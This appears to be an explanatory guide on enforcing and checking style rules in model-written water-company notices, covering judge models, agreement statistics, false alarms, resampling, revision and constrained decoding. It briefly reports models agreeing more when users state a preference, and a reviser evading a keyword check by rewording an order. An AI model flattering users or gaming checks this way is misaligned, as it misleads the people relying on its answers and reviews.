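Adding a confident tag such as "right?" now makes models agree less often on average. This is a recent change in most model families, at least compared with asking "Is Luna the better choice?" GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often when the user added "right?", while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. A tentative "maybe?" raised agreement, though some of the increase may be because "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can be read as saying only that Luna might be better.

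The newer models are still influenced by what the user wants. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement was 24 points higher on average than with the plain question, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh concludes that the resistant models react to the form of a tag question, not to the preference behind it. This may be because their training against sycophancy used many tag questions, but confirming that would require the companies' training data.

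An employee at the water company who wants a model's opinion of a draft should therefore leave out their own opinion. "Is this notice calm?" is a better question than "I'm happy with this notice. Is it calm?" "Which sentences in this notice could a reader take as an order?" is probably better still, because the model can't just answer yes.

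## How can broken rules be detected?

Broken rules can be detected by code, a judge model or people, depending on the rule. Code can count words, find a banned word and, with the help of a parser, identify the grammatical form of a sentence. It produces the same result every time and uses very little compute. Whether a sentence is an order, or whether a notice is calm, depends on how readers would understand it, so those rules need people or a judge model. A user might ask the model, for example, "Which sentences in this notice could a reader take as an order?"

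### Checking sentence type with code

To check "declarative sentences only", a program can go through the water notice in four steps:

1. Split the text into sentences, usually at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks.
2. Read the final punctuation. A question mark usually means that the sentence is interrogative.
3. Run a parser, a program that works out the grammatical relations between words, and look for the main verb and its subject. A bare verb without a subject, such as "Take" in "Take shorter showers", indicates an imperative.
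4. Treat a sentence with a subject and a main verb as declarative, unless an auxiliary verb comes before the subject, as in "Could households use less?"

Most sentences in a notice are easy to classify this way. The table includes some that aren't.

| Line in the notice | Likely result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Households should use less water this month. | declarative | none |
| Take shorter showers. | imperative | none |
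| Our engineer says, "Turn off the tap." | imperative, if the program splits off the quotation | The sentence as a whole is declarative |
| Report Leaks Here (a heading) | imperative, or joined to the next sentence | The company has to decide whether headings count |
| Could you fix that dripping tap (a heading) | declarative, if the program relies on punctuation | It is a question |
| You must use less water. | declarative | It can still be an order |

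Question marks are a good guide to which sentences are questions in text written by models. *Zero-Shot Controlled Generation with Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021) compared them with human judgments on 200 generated replies. Precision, the share of flagged items that are questions, was 0.99. Recall, the share of questions that the program flags, was 0.87. All the missed questions were of the "I wonder" type. "I wonder how much water your garden needs" is declarative in form, so the water company's checker should pass it, but a developer who wants a tutor to ask questions would probably count it as a question.

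*Where's the Question?* (2020) found that searching for question words as well raised recall but greatly reduced precision, because it also caught non-questions such as "just wait and see what happens".

Finding imperatives takes more grammatical analysis. Padovani, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CAIT*, built a tool that sorts utterances from conversations between children and adults into types such as questions, imperatives and fragments. The tool found 90.7% of the imperatives in a test set with their own parser, 88.8% with a standard parser, and 62.6% with no parser, using only the class of each word, such as noun or verb. A company's notice should be easier to sort because it has fewer false starts and unfinished sentences than a toddler's conversation. On 800 simple sentences written by a language model, the version without a parser was as accurate overall as the other two, though the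 model had written those sentences to be typical of each type.

The company would need to change this tool before using it. It checks for several verbs before it checks for imperatives, so "Turn off the tap and save money" would count as a complex sentence. It also treats "you" followed by a verb as an imperative, which works for "you put that down" but could misclassify "You use more water in summer". A checker for notices should examine each main clause separately.

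### Why code accepts "You must use less water"

The program correctly labels "You must use less water" as declarative, but the sentence can still be an order. People often make requests without the imperative too, even when they are talking to a machine. *A Supervised Approach To The Interpretation Of Imperative To-Do Lists* (2018) cites an analysis of requests to an entertainment assistant in which only 31% began with a bare verb.

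The company could add a rule that flags "you" followed by "must" or "have to". This would catch the sentence above, but it would also catch "You must use less water than your neighbours, to judge by your bill", which is an inference. It would still miss "We order every household to use less water". Such rules work better in legislation, where duties have fairly standard wording. In *Computational Identification of Regulatory Statements in EU Legislation* (2025), rules based on a parser correctly identified whether a sentence stated a regulation in 88 of 100 cases. But the researchers had devised the rules using the same 100 sentences, so accuracy on new sentences would probably be lower.

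### How well models label speech acts

A judge model can take the situation into account, and researchers usually test it by comparing its labels with a person's. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading. If a person and a model each call 10% of sentences commands, and each picks them at random, they will still agree on 82% of sentences ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance,

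$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

so kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In this example, agreement on 91% of sentences would give a kappa of only 0.5.

*Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (Yuan, De Kock and Leckie, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b to label sentences from online discussions. On 85 sentences that were also labelled by hand, agreement between the model's labels and the human ones (kappa) was 0.88 for five broad classes (assertive, directive, commissive, expressive and other) but 0.53 for 51 narrower ones. The higher figure is of limited use to the water company because the broad classes don't separate advice from orders. "Households should use less water" and "You must use less water" are both directives.

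People also find such distinctions hard. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three annotators labelled 100 messages as directive or collaborative. Their agreement was 0.51 on a version of kappa for several annotators. A model's agreement with their majority label ranged from 0.20 to 0.40, depending on the task the messages were about.

A language model used as a judge may label the same text differently each time it is run. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) used Gemini to sort 34,882 utterances by language models playing the game *Among Us* into Searle's five classes of speech act. All three runs gave the same label to 40.9% of utterances, and exactly two runs agreed on another 58.8%. On average, any two runs therefore agreed on about 60% of utterances ($0.409 + 0.588/3$). This is lower than the 72% agreement between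 Gemini and people on a sample of 50 utterances, which was also the rate of agreement between two people.

Milkowski and Weninger describe the variation as minor and report that 98% of utterances were directives. These two claims can't both be true of each separate run. If every run had labelled 98% of utterances as directives, at least 94% would have received that label all three times. The 98% may come from a majority vote, in which case about one in five labels in the individual runs was not "directive". A company that runs a judge once would get those individual labels, not the majority vote.

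### Judges that react to "must"

Judge models can also rely too heavily on the words that the simple rules look for. *Deontological Keyword Bias* asked people and GPT-4o to rate, from 0 to 5, how clearly sentences expressed an obligation. The sentences came from one collection about duties and another about everyday situations. Both kinds appeared with and without a phrase such as "must" or "ought to".

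| Sentences | Phrase of obligation | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | absent | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Everyday | present | 3.33 | 4.90 |
| About duties | absent | 3.11 | 0.30 |
| About duties | present | 4.17 | 4.95 |

The phrases influenced people too, but GPT-4o relied on them almost entirely. In a yes-or-no version, it found an obligation in 2% of everyday sentences without such a phrase and 98% of those with one. On a water notice, a judge like this would flag harmless sentences that contain "must" and miss orders that express a duty in other words.

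It might also flag the advice the company wants. On average, the models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, classified 86% of everyday sentences as expressing an obligation when "must" was added, and 79% when "should" was added.

Part of the problem was that the main prompt had models judge whether a sentence "is deontic", which a linguist could reasonably say of any advice with "should". When the models instead judged whether the sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o and two others found almost no obligations in the everyday sentences, but the remaining models still found many.

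Examples in the prompt helped as well. Without examples, the models found obligations in 88% of everyday sentences that contained the phrases, on average. Two positive examples, two negative ones and a request for reasoning reduced this to 28%, while the rate for sentences about duties stayed at 95%. But the researchers used different examples for the two collections, so they haven't shown that a single prompt can handle both.

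### Subtle persuasion is harder to detect

A developer may want to check for persuasion itself, for example in a summary that is supposed to be neutral. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can do this, using a dataset called Persuaficial. Four models paraphrased persuasive texts written by people, rewrote them to persuade more subtly or more strongly, and wrote new persuasive texts from one-sentence summaries of the originals. Four judge models then had to tell persuasive texts from non-persuasive ones, in sets with equal numbers of each.

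The scores are $F_1$ scores, which combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. These are the results for texts based on news articles:

| Judge | Human | Paraphrased | Subtle | Stronger | New text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

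Across all three English sources, subtle rewriting lowered the score by 20% on average. Five other languages showed the same pattern.

An $F_1$ score is easier to interpret if we work out what it implies. Suppose a judge flags a share $r$ of the persuasive texts and a share $f$ of the others. With equal numbers of each,

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + f}.$$

A judge that flags everything therefore scores 0.67. Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored 0.67 on persuasive posts written by people on a Reddit debating forum, so its verdicts there may have been of very little use.

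The formula also shows how much GPT-4.1 Mini missed. It could reach 0.90 on the new texts only if it flagged at most about 23% of the non-persuasive ones. If every test used the same non-persuasive texts, it caught roughly 25% to 31% of the subtle versions, compared with 59% to 72% of the human originals.

The subtle versions were harder to detect, but probably not mainly because the persuasion was gone. Two trained annotators checked 400 of the generated texts and accepted nearly 98% on the persuasion criteria, though that figure covers all four kinds of text together. The subtle versions contained more declarative sentences and uses of "might" than the human originals. A prompt that asks for calm statements pushes a text in the same direction, so an effective rule about tone could make any remaining persuasion harder to detect.

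Word lists are a more transparent alternative. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores a text on 15 dimensions, including urgency, authority and politeness, using fixed lists and rules. Most of the component scores are $1 - e^{-0.5m}$, where $m$ is the number of matches per 100 words, so two matches in 100 words give about 0.63. An editor can trace each score to the words that produced it, which is impossible when a judge gives a verdict without an explanation. But the lists detect only the cues they contain, and the scores don't measure whether a claim is true.

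### Judging one rule at a time

Lee, Koh and colleagues' *MCJudgeBench* (2026) is the most direct test of judges for this purpose. It contains 141 prompts with 653 rules in total, and one response to each prompt. Human annotators labelled each rule "yes" (satisfied), "partial" or "no". The judges saw all the rules for a response together and had to give a separate verdict on each.

Of the 653 correct labels, 555 are "yes", so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85% of the time, about as often as the best real judge. Such a judge would have a low macro-$F_1$ score, which averages the $F_1$ scores for the three labels, because it would score zero on the other two labels. The first row of the table is calculated from the label counts. The last column is the share of rules for which the verdict changed at least once over five runs with some randomness in the output.

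| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-$F_1$ | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 85.0% | 0.31 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 85.8% | 0.60 | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 84.8% | 0.60 | 14.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 82.2% | 0.59 | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 82.8% | 0.64 | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 80.9% | 0.62 | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 0.44 | 35.4% |

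The real judges found some violations, but they were much better at recognising satisfied rules. Most of them labelled "partial" cases as "yes" more often than as "partial". A water notice with nine calm sentences and one alarming one is a partial case, so the company would do better to ask the judge about each sentence than about the whole notice.

Stability is a poor guide to accuracy. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 seldom changed its verdict, but its macro-$F_1$ was lower than that of several less stable judges. Repeating a question can reveal uncertain verdicts, but not an error that the judge makes every time. Changing only the layout of the prompt or the order of the rules altered 3% to 11% of verdicts, even with randomness turned off.

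Only 51 of the 653 rules concern style, which includes tone, so the results may not hold for a rule such as "calm".

### How many flags are right?

Even a good checker can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a checker catches 90% of the notices that break a rule and wrongly flags 5% of those that follow it. The table shows the results for 1,000 notices.

| Notices that break the rule | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right | Violations missed |
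|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (30%) | 270 | 35 | 88.5% | 30 |
| 20 (2%) | 18 | 49 | 26.9% | 2 |

In general, if a share $\pi$ of outputs break the rule, the checker catches a share $s$ of them and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then the probability that a flag is right is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

With these error rates, more than half the flags are wrong when fewer than about 5.3% of notices break the rule. Models often stay below that rate on a single rule about tone or sentence type, so a company with an effective prompt should expect many false alarms. A person can quickly dismiss 49 false alarms, but a program that discards every flagged notice would throw away more good notices than bad ones.

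The share of flagged outputs is also a poor estimate of how often the model breaks the rule. In the second row, the checker flags 6.7% of notices, over three times the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that a judge's raw share is an unbiased estimate only when the judge is perfect. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If $p$ is the share flagged, the estimated violation rate is

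$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{p - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.067 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.02.$$

The correction needs good estimates of $s$ and $f$, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) obtains from a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. When violations are rare, a small error in $f$ changes the result a lot. If $f$ were really 4% instead of 5%, the estimate above would rise from 2% to 3.1%. Measuring a 5% false-flag rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 notices that people have confirmed to be good. A company that only wants to avoid printing a bad notice can skip the correction and have someone read the flagged notices.

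### A checking procedure for the water notice

The company's four rules need different checks.

| Rule | Checker | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative sentences only | code | Is any main clause an imperative or a question? |
| No commands | judge, sentence by sentence | Would a customer take this sentence from their water company as an order? |
| Calm | judge, sentence by sentence | Is the wording more alarming than the facts require? |
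| Urge households to use less water | judge, whole notice | Does the notice recommend using less water? |

The last question checks only whether the notice makes the recommendation, not whether it persuades anyone.

Each rule has a separate question because a verdict on one can influence the others. A judge that finds a sentence alarming may be more likely to call it an order. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) asks about one criterion at a time for this reason, citing research on similar "halo effects" in human ratings. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that each criterion added to a list creates more opportunities for interference. In MCJudgeBench, however, verdicts tended to be least stable for prompts with only two rules. The prompts with more rules were different prompts, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when the same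 rules are judged together rather than separately.

The judge also needs the relevant context, which here includes the sender, since the same "must" reads differently when it comes from a neighbour. In Pisan's tutor, a judge without access to the course materials rejected legitimate citations. According to the survey, judges' preference for their own outputs persists when the prompt changes, so it is sensible to use a judge from a different model family than the writer.

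The judge should be able to answer "yes", "no" or "unclear", with a person deciding the unclear cases. Forcing a yes or no on a sentence like "You'll want to use less water this month" would hide its ambiguity. Many of a judge's errors occur on items where people also disagree. In *Latent-IM* (2026), a model that labelled the moves in conversations matched the most common human label on 73.9% of all items, but on 90.5% of the items where all three annotators agreed.

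The "unclear" option also needs testing. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) argues that a model may decline to answer because of how the prompt is set out. If the judge's "unclear" verdicts don't fall mainly on sentences that human readers disagree about, the option isn't working as intended.

To measure how often the whole procedure errs, the company should have two people independently label a sample of notices without seeing the checker's verdicts. A random sample is good for measuring false flags but contains few violations, about four in 200 notices if the violation rate is 2%. The company can collect more by generating notices with a weaker prompt or writing violations on purpose, but these should include mild cases such as "You'll need to cut back". Persuaficial suggests that blatant violations are easier to catch, so testing only on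 those would make the checker look better than it is.

Even 50 violations give only a rough estimate of the checker's detection rate. If it caught 45 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. The company should also set aside some labelled notices while it adjusts the judge's questions, and use them only for the final measurement.

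## What works better after a violation, a fresh attempt or a revision?

When a checker flags a notice, the water company can discard it and draw another from the same prompt, which is resampling. It can also show the model the faulty notice with a report of the fault and ask for a corrected version, which is revision. Both fit into the same loop:

1. Generate: the model writes a notice.
2. Check: code and a judge model test it against each rule.
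3. Report: if the notice fails, the program records which rule it broke and where.
4. Retry: the model writes a new notice, or revises the old one using the report.
5. Stop: the loop ends when a notice passes or the program reaches its limit on tries.
6. Fall back: if nothing has passed, the program uses a notice that somebody approved in advance, or passes the case to a person.

A fresh attempt is usually enough if the model normally follows the rule and broke it by chance. Revision is more useful when the model seldom follows the rule on its own, provided it can act on a report of the violation.

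### How far fresh attempts get

Suppose each notice passes with probability $p$, independently of the others. All of $n$ notices fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.7$ and three tries, this is 97.3%. The expected number of draws $E$ satisfies $E = 1 + (1-p)E$, because the first draw always happens and the program starts over with probability $1-p$. Solving this gives $E = 1/p$, so at $p = 0.7$ the company needs about 1.4 draws per notice on average.

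The formula is too optimistic if some prompts are harder than others. If routine reminders pass 95% of the time, notices about an imminent cut-off pass 45% of the time, and there are equal numbers of each, the average is still 70%. But three tries succeed in only 91.7% of cases, because the hard prompts often fail repeatedly. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a more extreme example from mathematics. Llama 3 8B solved the average problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, it would have a 96% chance of success within ten tries, but the measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

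Resampling also needs randomness to produce a different result. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. The same prompt then produces the same notice, apart from small computational differences, so a model that fails once will keep failing on that prompt.

If the draws are random, the accepted notices have a convenient property. Write $P(y)$ for the probability that the model writes notice $y$ in a single draw. If $y$ passes the check, the probability that it is the first notice accepted is

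$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1-p)^{k-1} P(y) = \frac{P(y)}{p}.$$

Resampling discards each notice that breaks a rule and generates a new one, so accepted notices follow the model's own distribution, restricted to notices that pass, as Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) note in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*. If one passing notice was twice as likely as another before the check, it still is afterwards. However, resampling can shift the overall mix slightly towards shorter notices, because they have fewer chances to break a rule.

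### Retries with a fallible checker

So far we have assumed that the checker makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that it catches 90% of violations and flags 5% of good notices, as in the earlier example, and that 30% of drafts break a rule. It then wrongly accepts $0.30 \times 0.10 = 3\%$ of drafts and correctly accepts $0.70 \times 0.95 = 66.5\%$. Of the notices it accepts, $3/69.5$, or 4.3%, break a rule.

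More retries don't lower that share. They raise the chance that the checker accepts something, but each draw has the same mix of good and bad. In general, with $\pi$, $s$ and $f$ again standing for the violation rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, the checker accepts a share $\alpha = \pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)$ of all drafts. The chance of ending up with a good notice within $n$ tries is

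$$\frac{(1-\pi)(1-f)}{\alpha}\,\bigl[1-(1-\alpha)^n\bigr],$$

which is Iyengar's formula in different notation. The fraction at the front is a ceiling, here 95.7%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) made a similar point about wrong answers that pass software tests or a judge model.

On a hard prompt, retries can substantially raise the share of requests that end with the company printing a bad notice. The last three columns of the table give this share for the same checker at different rates of rule-breaking drafts.

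| Drafts that break a rule | Accepted notices that break a rule | 1 try | 3 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 4.3% | 3.0% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 48.6% | 9.0% | 22.3% | 42.4% |

In the last row, the model is nearly always wrong, so each extra try is mostly another chance for a violation to go undetected. This is a good reason to limit retries even if computing is almost free.

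The company could also have the judge check each notice three times and take the majority verdict. If the judge's misses were independent, the share of violations it missed would fall from 10% to 2.8%. But a judge that misses an order once will often miss it again, and other judges may miss it too. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight judge models. On those problems, majority voting made accepted answers less reliable in the long run, though this did not happen on a set of science questions. Improving the prompt is safer. If only 10% of drafts broke a rule, 1.2% of accepted notices would break one with the same checker.

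These calculations assume fresh drafts. They are harder to apply to revisions, because the model receives the checker's report and may change only what was flagged. For example, if the report is "contains 'must'", the model could replace "You must use less water" with "You are required to use less water", which is still an order but may pass a checker that relies on keywords.

### Revision with perfect feedback

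Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, removed the fallible checker to see how well models revise. Code checked each draft and gave the model a complete and correct list of the remaining faults. The model also saw its earlier drafts and reports, and it had up to eight revisions. Each of 19 models attempted 480 tasks in each of three families:

- length: write exactly the requested number of words, from 10 to 500, and keep certain words or phrases
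- wording: use particular words, in many tasks at given positions or at the ends of sentences
- combined: write a set number of sentences while avoiding certain words or keeping each sentence within a length range

The table shows the percentage of tasks whose first draft satisfied every rule, and the percentage solved by the eighth revision.

| Model | Length | Wording | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
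| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 → 99.6 | 71.9 → 99.8 | 96.5 → 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 → 99.0 | 52.9 → 98.8 | 98.5 → 99.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 → 96.2 | 51.3 → 82.3 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 → 79.4 | 33.3 → 50.8 | 71.3 → 97.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 → 30.0 | 24.6 → 40.2 | 75.0 → 97.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 → 1.5 | 22.7 → 24.2 | 26.0 → 26.5 |

Averaged over the three families, final success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

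GPT-5.6 Sol's score on length is strong evidence for revision. Nine independent drafts with a 5.2% success rate would include a correct one at most 38% of the time, while one draft and eight revisions produced a correct one 99.6% of the time. A model revising its draft can use feedback such as "seven words too many", which a fresh attempt lacks. By contrast, Qwen3 1.7B hardly benefited from revision. Fresh drafts might have worked better for it on the combined tasks, where about a quarter of its first drafts passed, but the study did not test this.

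Many failures came from models that stopped changing their drafts. In 79% to 90% of failed attempts, depending on the family, the model returned a complete draft identical to an earlier one. About 50% to 70% of failed attempts ended with three identical drafts in a row. Twelve of the models ran at temperature zero, which could encourage repetition, but random sampling didn't greatly change the success rates of the three models that Jiang and colleagues retested on length.

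Attempts with more repeated drafts in the first four revisions were much less likely to succeed in the next four, even after adjusting for how far the current draft was from its target. The team also let 144 selected failures continue for up to 32 revisions in total. Only 12 succeeded, ten of them by Llama 3.1 8B.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the earlier dialogue keeps a model stuck. In length tasks where a model had begun to repeat itself, they removed everything except the task, the current draft and its report. This raised the share of next drafts that were new by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose much less, from 10.8% to 21.7% and from 3.3% to 8.3%, respectively. With other models and tasks, clearing the history sometimes made repetition more likely, and it usually changed final success by only a few points. Clearing the history is easy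 to try, but most stuck attempts will still fail.

Changing the reviser made more difference. When Llama 3.1 8B and another model revised the same drafts on length tasks, Llama's success rate was 42 to 77 points higher. Llama also did slightly better with other models' drafts than with its own. A company whose model revises poorly could therefore keep it for drafting and use a different model for revision.

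This study tests length and wording, not tone. Revision might work less well for tone, because feedback from code can include the exact number of words to cut, but no feedback can be as precise about how much calmer a notice should be. On the other hand, exact word counts are unusually hard for models, and most already write calmly when prompted to.

### What the report should contain

Models also fail to make full use of good feedback on questions of fact. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama and Claude models up to ten attempts at questions on mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four attempts, then levelled off below what the models could have reached by using all the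 valid feedback. On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out. Raising the temperature step by step and forbidding earlier wrong answers helped, but didn't close the gap.

Detailed feedback still worked much better than a bare rejection. On 30 competition problems in mathematics, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% when it was given explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. The best current models are far stronger at mathematics than this older one, but specific feedback will probably still help more than a bare rejection.

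Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, recommend telling the model how to correct a fault as well as what the fault is. When a model repaired rules it had drafted for a computer program, including the correction raised the number fixed at the first request from five to ten out of ten. For the water notice, the report might read: "Sentence 3, 'You must use less water', reads as an order. Write it as advice with 'should' and leave the other sentences unchanged."

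They call the loop of checking, reporting and retrying "critique and repair" and distinguish six kinds of failure that need different responses. The examples here come from the water notice.

| Failure | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | The notice comes with a note to the editor | State the problem and ask again, up to a limit |
| Not grounded | A figure that is not in the company's data | Reject the statement and give the reason |
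| Not allowed | "Use less water" | Refuse it and tell the model why |
| Incomplete | No recommendation to use less water | State what is missing |
| Failed call | The model does not reply | Stop, and don't record it as an unclear verdict |
| Plausible but wrong | A calm, well-written claim that is false | Check a source or ask a second reader or a person |

Checking the text alone can't detect a failure of the last kind, so a notice that passes every check may still be wrong. The program in *Hybrid AI Patterns* stops after a fixed number of tries, or earlier if the same error message comes back twice.

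Oliveira (2026), in *Less Is More*, describes a similar loop in a word game that runs small models on a phone. Giving the reason for a rejection worked better than repeating the prompt, but the model often returned the word it had just had rejected unless the new prompt excluded it. Output became repetitive after several puzzles in one session, so the program started a new session every five puzzles. The model also kept choosing words of the wrong length, and Oliveira eventually took the words from a fixed list instead, which removed the problem. These are one developer's observations, not results from a controlled test.

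### Direct comparisons

Only a few studies compare revision with fresh attempts directly, and none of those described here concerns tone. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on mathematics and reasoning problems, with the same computing budget for both. The models had to find their own mistakes without an outside report. In the main experiments, 49% of first revisions reproduced the solution exactly. When a model revises at temperature zero from a prompt containing only the problem and the current solution, an exact copy means that all further revisions will be copies too. The method therefore starts a fresh solution when a revision is an exact copy.

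Even so, spending the whole budget on fresh solutions and taking the most common answer was as accurate as the method that used revision on three of five sets of mathematics problems, and more accurate on the other two. The result depended on whether revision corrected more answers than it made wrong. Where it clearly did, the method that used revision was 1.3 points more accurate on average, but where it did the opposite, fresh solutions were 8.7 points more accurate.

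Two studies of computer code used outside checkers. In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026), a project on numerical methods, a model whose proposal had failed either refined it or started over. The checker accepted 20 of 42 refined proposals and 25 of 55 fresh ones, no detectable difference. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tested programs with machine-checkable proofs of correctness. For the same amount of computing, the open model GPT-OSS-120B did better with fresh attempts than with long chains of repairs, while a stronger Gemini model kept improving as it received more error reports. These results and the large differences in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* suggest that revision suits strong models better than weak ones.

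If only one sentence in a notice is at fault, there is also a simple argument for revising just that sentence. At the 2% risk per sentence assumed earlier, a fresh ten-sentence notice passes about 82% of the time. Replacing only the faulty sentence keeps the nine good ones, so the revised notice should pass about 98% of the time. The 98% figure is probably a little optimistic, because the faulty sentence may express the part of the message that is hardest to phrase without giving an order.

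The company can test this by having a program choose at random between a fresh draft and a revision whenever a notice fails. People who don't know which method produced the result can then judge it. Detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 85% takes about 120 failures per method. Random assignment matters because failed notices come more often from hard prompts, so comparing their revisions with all first drafts would make revision look worse than it is.

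### Revising several drafts at once

A program can combine the two methods by revising several independent drafts in parallel and stopping when one of them passes. Hwang, Seo and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Feature-Constrained Difficulty Control in Reading Comprehension Item Generation*. Their system writes a passage and a set of answer options to exact specifications, such as vocabulary level, sentence length and how much reasoning an option requires. Judge models and code report the violations, one model plans the correction and others carry it out. If a fault persists for several rounds, the system tells the planner to try something more drastic, such as cutting and rewriting the passage in question.

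With a single prompt, none of Qwen3-32B's items and 2.5% of GPT-5's met every specification. Sampling more items helped, but going from five to ten samples helped much less than going from one to five. Revision worked far better for passages, where most models came close to 100% within 20 rounds.

The answer options were harder. With one draft, two of the three models tested stayed below 60% even after 100 rounds of revision. With five drafts in parallel, all three reached 100%. This is roughly what we would expect if the drafts were independent, because if revision fixes each draft with probability 0.6, it fixes at least one of five with probability $1 - 0.4^5$, or about 99%. The two smaller models with five drafts also did better than Qwen3-32B with one.

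Qwen3-32B needed about half as many rounds with five drafts as with one, but each round then involved up to five revisions, so it may have done about two and a half times as much work. For the smaller models, the extra drafts were clearly worthwhile, since further revision of a single draft achieved little. In the main experiment, only 92% of finished items by Qwen3-32B met every specification, possibly because another model polished each passage after the last revision, apparently without a further check. The water company should therefore run its checks after any polishing.

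### Blocking violations as the model writes

Some rules need no retry because software can prevent the violation. Constrained decoding masks (sets to zero the probability of) any next token that would make the rule impossible to satisfy. The rule is often a formal grammar, which defines exactly which strings are allowed.

Masking banned words guarantees compliance if the model finishes the text, but it can distort what the model writes. Suppose the rule bans "must", and a model starts half of its notices with "Households" and half with "You". After "Households" it writes "should" 90% of the time and "must" 10%, and after "You" it writes "should" 10% of the time and "must" 90%. With "must" masked, half of the notices still start with "You", although only 10% of the notices that comply without masking do.

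| Opening | No rule | Resampling | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households should | 45% | 90% | 50% |
| You should | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Households must | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| You must | 45% | 0% | 0% |

With masking, the software lets the model choose "You" half the time, because "You" can still lead to a valid sentence, and then forces it to continue with "should". The result is an opening that the model would seldom have chosen. To keep the model's own preferences, the software would need to weight each token by $c$, the probability that the text will satisfy the rule if the model continues freely from there:

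$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{valid}) = \frac{P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\, c(y_{\le t})}{\sum_v P(v \mid y_{<t})\, c(y_{<t}, v)}.$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, $y_{\le t}$ is the text including the new token, and the sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Masking treats $c$ as 1 whenever it is above zero. In the example, $c$ should be 0.9 after "Households" and 0.1 after "You".

Resampling keeps valid outputs in the right proportions, but it can waste many drafts. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked a Llama model for test files that had to follow a strict grammar, only two of 500 drafts were valid, or about one in 250.

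Adaptive rejection sampling avoids both problems by excluding openings that have already failed. If the first draft begins "You must", the program removes that opening, which had a 45% probability, and rescales the remaining 55% to total 100%. The next draft starts with "You" 9% of the time, and its chance of passing rises from 50% to 91%. The two valid openings keep their original ratio of nine to one.

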